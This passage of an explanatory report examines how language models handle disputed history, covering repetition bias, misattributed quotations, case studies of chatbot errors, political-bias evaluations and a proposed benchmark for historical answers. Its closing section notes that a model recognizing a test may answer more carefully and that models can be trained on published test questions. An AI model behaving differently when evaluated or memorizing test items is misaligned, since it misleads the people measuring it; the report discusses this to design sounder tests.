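The two small models treated reprints as confirmation, and the note had little effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected or declined to accept every claim once it had the note, and did nearly as well with only a table of each report's source. Rewording the reports weakened this effect. When the note said that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted 36 percent of the false claims.

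These models are not the latest, and the test allowed only "true" or "false" as answers, although a careful reader with one unknown source would answer "I can't tell". But when Metales and colleagues let phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro say they were unsure, both models were still much more likely to answer "true" when given three reprints than when given one report.

Schuster and colleagues found that a model can treat mere repetition as support. Showing the same social media user's table twice reversed the models' usual preference for the government's version. When a single table was instead attributed to two social media users, which added a supporter without repeating any text, the models mostly still favored the government's version. Repeating the text therefore had more effect than adding a supporter. Telling models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Further training of one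 small model removed nearly four-fifths of the effect.

More recent models do better when told where the reports come from. In a direct comparison by Zhang and colleagues, two speakers either passed on the same original record or each had a separate one. Changing this shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. GPT-6 Sol's much smaller shift in the table above comes from scenarios that also varied the sources' past accuracy and the quality of their evidence, so the model can take shared origins into account but doesn't always do so.

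Medical research has a similar problem, because several papers may report one clinical trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models can recognize that papers report the same trial and still give them too much weight as separate evidence. It also cites research in which paraphrases of one document persuaded models more than distinct documents did.

Historians seldom know in advance which sources copied others. They have to work it out from shared mistakes, identical phrases, or a story that first appears in one book and then in all the later ones. In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the origin of each report, so models would probably do worse with unlabeled popular histories.

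### Quotation and endorsement

A document can contain a claim without its author agreeing with it. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok, then asked questions a reporter might ask. Of 40 answers, 12 contained at least one statement that the documents didn't support. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More typically, they presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as a fact about TikTok, or a worry quoted in an article as their own statement.

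The sample is small, only one person graded the answers, and the tools date from the summer of 2025. But the error would be especially damaging in contested history, where who is speaking often matters most. The sentence "The *London Gazette* reported that the colonists fired first" is true, but without its first five words it presents the British account of an open question as fact. Summaries of summaries make the problem worse, because a later summary can't restore an attribution missing from the one it is based on.

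The tools also made statements about the documents that nothing in the documents supported, for instance that an article was "written for a general audience". Readers may trust an answer more when it includes such statements, because they look like sourcing, which means considering where a text came from.

### *Der Giftpilz*

*Der Giftpilz* ("The Poisonous Mushroom") is an antisemitic children's book published in 1938. Germany annexed Austria that March, and the Nazis attacked Jews across Germany in the November pogrom, so when the book came out relative to these events affects how historians interpret it. In *The Presence of Absence*, Lorna Waddington (2026), a historian at the University of Leeds, describes asking ChatGPT for the exact publication date.

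ChatGPT first named Julius Streicher as the author, but Streicher was the publisher and Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. After Waddington pointed this out, ChatGPT corrected itself and mentioned a reference to the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary. She found the entry in the diary. In a later session, ChatGPT told her that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third session, it gave her a link that it described as a scholarly resource, but the link led to a neo-Nazi edition with a tribute to Streicher as a martyr.

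The denial about Goebbels may be the most dangerous of these errors because it is the hardest to check. Anyone with the diary can quickly look up a dated entry, but confirming that Goebbels never mentioned a book means searching every volume. A student would probably accept the answer and stop looking. The neo-Nazi edition, correctly described, could have been useful to a historian studying how postwar extremists republished Nazi books. But ChatGPT called it scholarly, leaving out what a reader needed to know to use it safely.

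Waddington also asked Gemini to analyze a passage from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Gemini attributed it to the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and interpreted it accordingly. Because Gemini had the wrong author, all the historical context it added was wrong too, however coherent. Supplying a document therefore doesn't guarantee a sound reading.

One expert selected these cases, so they don't show how often such errors occur. Waddington thinks the failures are not bugs that developers will patch, but a handful of sessions can't establish that. She also finds the tools useful. They have helped her build archival databases in days instead of months and led her to Japanese foreign ministry records she hadn't known existed.

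### Breen's tests

The historian Benjamin Breen was more enthusiastic in *The leading AI models are now good historians*, from January 2025. GPT-4o transcribed a passage of sixteenth-century Italian handwriting with about half a dozen small errors, none of which changed the meaning much. OpenAI's o1 transcribed and analyzed a page from a Mexican medical manuscript, and pointed out a detail on the chest of a drawn figure that Breen had missed. When Breen gave o1 quotations from the philosopher William James about the scientist Francis Galton, it suggested eight ways to interpret them, which Breen compared to the work of a first-year doctoral student.

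Breen's tests mostly asked models to read documents and come up with ideas about them. None asked a model to decide between witnesses who contradicted each other. In the Mexican example, o1 also suggested that the manuscript, which is from the 1770s, dated from the late seventeenth or early eighteenth century, a mistake Breen doesn't discuss. An error of half a century or more would matter a great deal if the date determined whether the writer could have seen an event.

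Both historians knew their material well enough to catch the models' mistakes, and with that safeguard they found the models useful. They differ partly because they asked for different things. You can check a transcription against the page in front of you, but checking a claim about who wrote a book or who mentioned it requires other sources. Breen also has a reservation related to flattening. He thinks models tend toward the median view of a subject, and he found even o1's "boundary-pushing" ideas well informed but predictable.

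### What web search adds

Besides bringing in recent scholarship, web search gives users links, so they can open the source, as Waddington did. Citations may also reduce errors. In Hagar and colleagues' test, 13 percent of answers from NotebookLM, which cites passages for its claims, contained an unsupported statement, compared with 40 percent each for ChatGPT and Gemini. However, NotebookLM was working from documents the researchers had chosen, and the open web is a much worse collection.

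Giving models retrieved documents doesn't always help. On the Chinese test, the seven commercial models averaged 20.2 when they could draw on retrieved documents and 23.1 when the researchers just told them to act as historians. Gao and colleagues blame the shortage of good ancient sources in the collections they searched, which left the models with irrelevant fragments. Retrieval is likely to have the same problem with any event whose best evidence is in an archive or an expensive monograph.

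Search also brings unreliable pages into the answer. According to *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), systems that use search usually treat every retrieved document as equally valid. The paper proposes multiplying each document's similarity to the question by a reliability rating for its type of source. A close match from an unreliable source might then score 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and rank below a looser match from a reliable source, which scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. This could lower the ranking of a neo-Nazi edition. But a fixed high rating for government websites would also raise the Turkish foreign ministry's account of 1915, so for history the rating would have to depend on the subject.

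Many web pages are also copies of one another. Metales and colleagues found that about 19 percent of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Their detection software caught most lightly edited reprints but missed every article that a language model had reworded. As people publish more machine-written text, a search for an obscure massacre may return ten pages that look independent but all derive from one encyclopedia entry.

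*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs a model judge to trace each source's support for a claim to its "evidence root", the original interview, measurement or dataset, and to count roots instead of websites. This rule is useful here because ten web pages that say 300,000 people died in Nanjing may all share one root, the judgment of the 1947 tribunal. In that case, a good answer would name the tribunal and say how it reached the figure.

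Historians would need a stricter rule for witnesses. Barker and Lister were officers on the same expedition, but their accounts of Lexington have separate roots under this definition, so a model would count them as independent confirmations of the British version.

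## How should a model's handling of disputed history be tested?

Tests of document reasoning show whether a model can judge evidence, but few people give a chatbot a set of historical documents to assess. Most just ask a question. OpenAI and Anthropic have built tests of whether replies to such questions are politically fair, and academic researchers have measured how many points of view the replies include. Nearly all of this work concerns present-day politics and values, so each method has gaps when applied to history.

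### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, mostly from US party platforms and cultural debates. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal one, a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, and the charged conservative one begins, "Our country is being invaded". Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers for five kinds of bias, each from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI's examples are political, but each kind of bias has an equivalent in history.

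| Axis | What the grader penalizes | A historical equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint | Putting a Ukrainian user's word "genocide" in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Amplifying the user's political stance | Answering an angry question about Hiroshima in angrier terms |
| Personal political expression | Presenting opinions as the model's own | "I think Truman was wrong" |
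| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one legitimate view and omitting others | Explaining Japan's surrender only by the Soviet attack |
| Political refusals | Declining to answer without good reason | Refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square |

The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Answers stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed more bias on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. OpenAI also graded a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code, so it is a poor measure of how often answers to political questions are biased.

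None of the five axes measures whether an answer is true. A bland sentence about the tragedy of Nanjing insults nobody, expresses no opinion and favors neither side, so it would probably score well. The axis for asymmetric coverage comes closest to detecting flattening, but it applies only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and the grader must decide whether they do. A grader that treated Katyn as an open question would penalize the correct answer. OpenAI also excluded web search and focused on American English, although some of the largest differences in answers about history appear between languages.

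### Anthropic's paired prompts

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one to argue for Democratic healthcare policy and one to argue for Republican healthcare policy. The 1,350 pairs covered 150 topics in American politics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the first answer was better, the second was better, or both were similarly helpful. Anthropic counted a pair as even-handed if the grader gave "similarly helpful" a probability above one half.

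Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 on 96, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94, GPT-5 on 89 and Llama 4 on 66. Small differences between models mean little, because Anthropic ran its own models with their usual system instructions, which ask for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 46 percent, and Sonnet 4.5 had 35 percent, which Anthropic corrected from 28 percent eleven days after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, still has a section on political even-handedness.

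Paired prompts reward the wrong behavior when a historical question is settled. Suppose one prompt asks for an essay arguing that Soviet forces shot the Polish officers at Katyn, and the other asks for an essay arguing that German forces did. A model that writes two equally persuasive essays gets a perfect score, while a model that writes the first and corrects the false claim in the second looks biased. Anthropic did not design the test for such cases, and its guidelines call for several perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The test would work well for Hiroshima, where it could show whether a model argues better for the bombing than against it.

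### Counting the views in an answer

Researchers have also measured Overton pluralism. A response is Overton-pluralistic if it includes every reasonable answer to the question. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) named the property after the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores models on how well their answers represent different viewpoints. The researchers gave 1,208 Americans three questions each from a set of 60 about values and politics. Participants wrote down their own views, rated how well eight models' answers represented those views, and voted on one another's statements. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

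On a question about gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer covering two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who held it. The same answer would then score about 0.66, because 61 percent of participants held one of the two views and 5 percent held the other. The eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on the unweighted score. Pooling the best answers from all eight would have reached only 0.69.

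In an earlier study, models that covered more viewpoints also tended to seem more politically slanted to readers. The correlation (−0.41) comes from only seven models, so it could easily be chance. But it is plausible, because a bland answer can look neutral by leaving so much out. Training a model only to appear neutral might therefore increase flattening.

Neither version of the score suits disputed history, because the first counts every viewpoint equally and the second weights viewpoints by how many people hold them, whatever the evidence. The definition of "reasonable" also admits any view with which "significant swaths of the population would agree", which in Turkey would include denial of the Armenian genocide. Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out questions that depend on factual recall.

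Newer measures deal with parts of the problem. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana et al., 2026) compared models' answers with the opinions in Reddit threads and found that the answers covered fewer opinions once the user had revealed a belief. A peer reviewer objected that most of the paper records whether a view is present, not how common it is. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) measures how prominent each topic is and how post-training changes that. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), which uses book reviews, scores the range of perspectives separately from their distribution. These studies compare models with what people write or think, but a test for history also needs a standard based on evidence.

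### Building a test for history

A better test could combine these methods with historians' judgment. The version described here is an illustration that nobody has tried, and its numbers are invented.

First, a panel of historians divides each question into settled and open parts. For the question "When did the Nazi leadership decide to murder the Jews of Europe?", the panel would list the murders themselves as settled, including the mass shootings in Soviet territory in 1941, and the date of the decision as open. It would then list three positions on the date: that the key decisions fell between summer and October 1941, that there was no single decision but a series of escalations, and that Hitler decided in December 1941. It would also list false claims to watch for, such as the claim that the lack of a written order casts doubt on the murders.

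The historians should finish these lists before anyone sees a model's answers, because the lists shape every score. Kwok (2026) makes a similar point in *Benchmarking and the Construction of Entities in the Humanities* about tests in the humanities, which increasingly begin by defining the things to be measured.

Graders then check whether the answer states, softens, omits or contradicts each settled fact. Exaggeration also counts as an error, so an answer that doubles a death toll loses points. The panel marks which facts even a short answer must include. For example, an 80-word museum label about the decision must mention the murders but can leave out the missing order.

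Graders next score the positions an answer includes. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, recommend pairing coverage, the share of the listed positions that an answer includes, with validity, the share of the answer's positions that are on the list. An answer that gave all three positions on the date and added a denier's claim as a fourth would have perfect coverage but a validity of 75 percent. Without the validity score, a model could do well by including every claim ever made about the date. Graders also check attribution. An answer that credits Christopher Browning with the December date includes a real position but attributes it to the wrong historian.

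### Scoring the weight of each position

To set a standard for weight, each historian divides 100 points among the positions according to how well the evidence supports them. Suppose the averages are 70 for summer to October, 25 for a series of escalations, and 5 for December. The test then needs the weights that the answer conveys, which we can call *a*, *b* and *c*. The score is half the sum of the differences:

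distance = ½ × (|70 − *a*| + |25 − *b*| + |5 − *c*|)

Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is the number of points that would have to move between positions to match the historians. Without the halving, each misplaced point would count twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra.

| Weights conveyed by the answer | Differences | Points off | Positions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
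| 70, 25, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| 70, 30, 0 | 0, 5, 5 | 5 | 2 of 3 |
| 50, 50, 0 | 20, 25, 5 | 25 | 2 of 3 |
| 100, 0, 0 | 30, 25, 5 | 30 | 1 of 3 |
| 33, 33, 33 | 37, 8, 28 | 37 | 3 of 3 |

A test needs to score both coverage and weight. The answer that treats all three positions as equals has perfect coverage, so coverage alone would rank it level with the best answer. Its weights are 37 points off, though, compared with 30 for the answer that gives only the leading position. The weight score alone can understate an omission, since an answer can leave out the December date altogether and be only 5 points off. Wu and Bodhwani give a similar example, in which the distance is small even though a view that one person in ten holds is missing.

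The weight score also depends on how the historians draw up the list. If they had merged the two smaller positions into one worth 30 points, the same answer, weighted 50 and 50, would be 20 points off instead of 25. This is another reason to settle the list in advance.

The number of words an answer devotes to each position is easy to count but is a poor measure of how much weight the answer gives that position. A model might write one short sentence saying that most historians favor summer to October 1941, then three sentences explaining how a policy can escalate without a single decision. Most of the words would concern the second position, yet readers would know that it had less support. Refuting a false claim also usually takes more words than making it.

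A better test would be to have people who don't know the subject read the answer and divide 100 points among the positions according to how much support they think each has among historians. This measures the impression the answer leaves, which matters more than its layout. Unlike word counts, readers' estimates would also show the effect Derek Koehler found, in which quoting both sides hides agreement among experts.

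### Languages, users and writing tasks

Testers should ask a model each question in several languages, as different tasks, and as users who describe themselves in different ways. A user might mention being a teacher in Warsaw, or say that the lack of a written order from Hitler makes the Holocaust doubtful. The settled facts and the weight given to each interpretation should stay nearly the same across versions, while the tone, length and examples can change. Testers should run each version several times, as Guey and colleagues did in their comparison of languages, because a model's answers vary even when the question stays the same.

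An average over languages can hide serious errors. Suppose historians divide 100 points equally between two positions, and a model's answers convey a split of 80 to 20 in Russian but 20 to 80 in Ukrainian. The model's average matches the historians' split, but people reading in either language get an answer that is 30 points off. The test should report each language separately and highlight the worst result.

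Some tasks need fewer scores. If a user openly asks for the best case for the December date, they want a one-sided answer, so only the scores for settled facts and attributions should count. Keeping the scores separate is useful in general, because adding them together would let a model make up for denying a massacre by being very balanced about its causes.

### What schools have learned about testing

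Teachers have faced a similar problem, because a student can know how to judge a source and still not do it. Nokes (2017), in *Exploring Patterns of Historical Thinking through Eighth-Grade Students’ Argumentative Writing*, gave 427 pupils seven of the Lexington documents and a painting of the battle. The pupils wrote about whether the painting was accurate before they were asked which documents they trusted, since asking earlier might have prompted them to think about sources.

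About 41 percent of the pupils never mentioned a source. Another 39 percent judged the sources sensibly when asked, but had not used those judgments in their arguments. One girl cited a novel as evidence that a painting was accurate, then later explained that novelists make stories more or less dramatic. Only about one pupil in twenty used criticism of the sources to support an argument.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one model nearly always identified the more reliable source but then ignored its reliability when choosing between accounts. Testers should therefore ask the model for its account first, and only later how reliable the sources are. They should give credit only if the model's judgment of the sources affects its account.

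Nokes sorted the essays into five levels, from ignoring sources to using them in an argument, but had trouble ranking the middle ones because it was unclear whether naming a source without judging it was better or worse than judging it badly. Reversing those two levels hardly changed the scale's correlation with the number of times pupils discussed sources (.861 instead of .864). The same doubt applies to HistoricalMisinfo's scale, which always ranks sanitizing as worse than false balance. Testers can avoid ranking the failures by counting each kind separately.

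### Who picks the experts?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues let a sample of the public define the viewpoints, which makes sense for questions about values but would bring national myths into a test of history. Computer scientists wrote HistoricalMisinfo's accounts without historians. Using experts costs more, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns that it may be hard to scale.

Historical associations in several countries should probably nominate the panel from people who have published research based on the original documents, with no developer or government choosing a majority. The organizers should publish the panel's names, points and reasons. They should also ask whether each member could publish the opposite conclusion without losing a job or facing prosecution. A panel on colonial Kenya would need people who have worked with survivors' testimony as well as British files, and it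 could list "officials destroyed some of the records" among the settled facts.

Such a panel can still be wrong, as leading American historians once were about Reconstruction. Putting a date on each set of weights and revising it every few years would at least let new evidence change the standard. This work might limit a test to 50 questions, which is too few to estimate how often models make mistakes across all of history but enough to show large differences between models.

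### When the experts disagree

Disagreement among the historians shows how precise the weight score can be. Suppose three of them split 100 points 80/15/5, 70/25/5 and 60/35/5. The average is 70/25/5, and the first and third historians are each 10 points away from it. A model's answer that is also 10 points away is no further from the average than two of the three experts, so the test shouldn't penalize it.

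Sometimes the panel will split into groups. On whether the Holodomor was genocide, genocide scholars might give "yes" 80 points and historians of the Soviet Union might give it 30. The average of 55 would describe neither group. The test should keep the two groups' weights separate and check whether the model's answer identifies which scholars favor which view.

The panel may also disagree about whether something is settled. If one member's objection were enough to make any fact count as open, the test would have the same weakness as Charles Bailey's rule that a matter is controversial whenever people disagree about it. The objector should have to give written evidence, and the other members should have to answer it. If the objector still has a serious case, the panel can treat the matter as open and give the minority position a small weight.

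### Judges that share the model's bias

Historians can't read thousands of answers, so a large test will need model judges. These are trained on much the same text as the models they grade, and may miss the same omissions. Agreement between judges doesn't rule this out. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of pairs of answers. But most pairs were even-handed, so the two would often have agreed by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was only 0.55, which implies about 82 percent agreement by chance alone. People agreed 85 percent of the time in a similar exercise, so the models were more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

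Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, when grading pairs of answers, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives. Claude marked such pairs down. A history test with GPT-5 as its only judge could therefore reward answers that reduce a dispute to such generalities.

Narrow questions reduce the effect of a judge model's bias. A historian can write down beforehand the answer to "Does this answer say who carried out the shootings?", but the result of "Is this answer balanced?" depends entirely on how the judge model interprets balance. Judge models should also come from several developers, and none should decide the result for a model from its own developer.

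The organizers can measure the judges' accuracy by planting errors. They take sound answers, delete mentions of the perpetrators from some, insert a denier's claim into others, and count how many of these errors the judges catch in each language. Suppose the judges catch 80 percent of planted omissions and wrongly flag 5 percent of complete answers. If they flag 11 percent of a model's answers, the true share of answers with omissions, *x*, follows from 0.80*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*) = 0.11, which gives 8 percent. This correction works only if the planted errors resemble real ones, so historians still need to grade a random sample. Nokes had two people score the same 75 essays, and let one of them score the rest only after the two had agreed closely (a kappa above 0.8 on both parts of the grading). A panel could require the same level of agreement from its graders, human or model.

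### Training to the test

Developers have good reasons to want high scores. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025) describes how the Trump administration's purchasing rules have turned complaints of bias into a business risk. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to train its models as well as test them. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can check the work, but anyone can also train on them.

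Training a model to do well on a good test can be useful. Fu and colleagues rewarded small models for covering more perspectives, and those models also wrote shorter answers than models that were only told to cover them. But a model may learn the published questions, or a stock phrase such as "historians hold three main views", without improving on other subjects.

School examiners write new papers every year so that students can't memorize the answers. A test of history for models could likewise keep most of its questions secret, publish them once they are retired, and include events that few people have written about online. The questions should read like ones users ask, because a model that recognizes a test may answer more carefully than usual. An independent body should run the test and replace the questions often, since sending them to a company's chatbot reveals them to the company.

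Testers can check whether a developer trained a model on published test questions by comparing its results on those questions with its results on new ones of similar difficulty. If the model states 90 percent of the settled facts on the published questions but 70 percent on the new ones, the developer probably trained it on the published questions.
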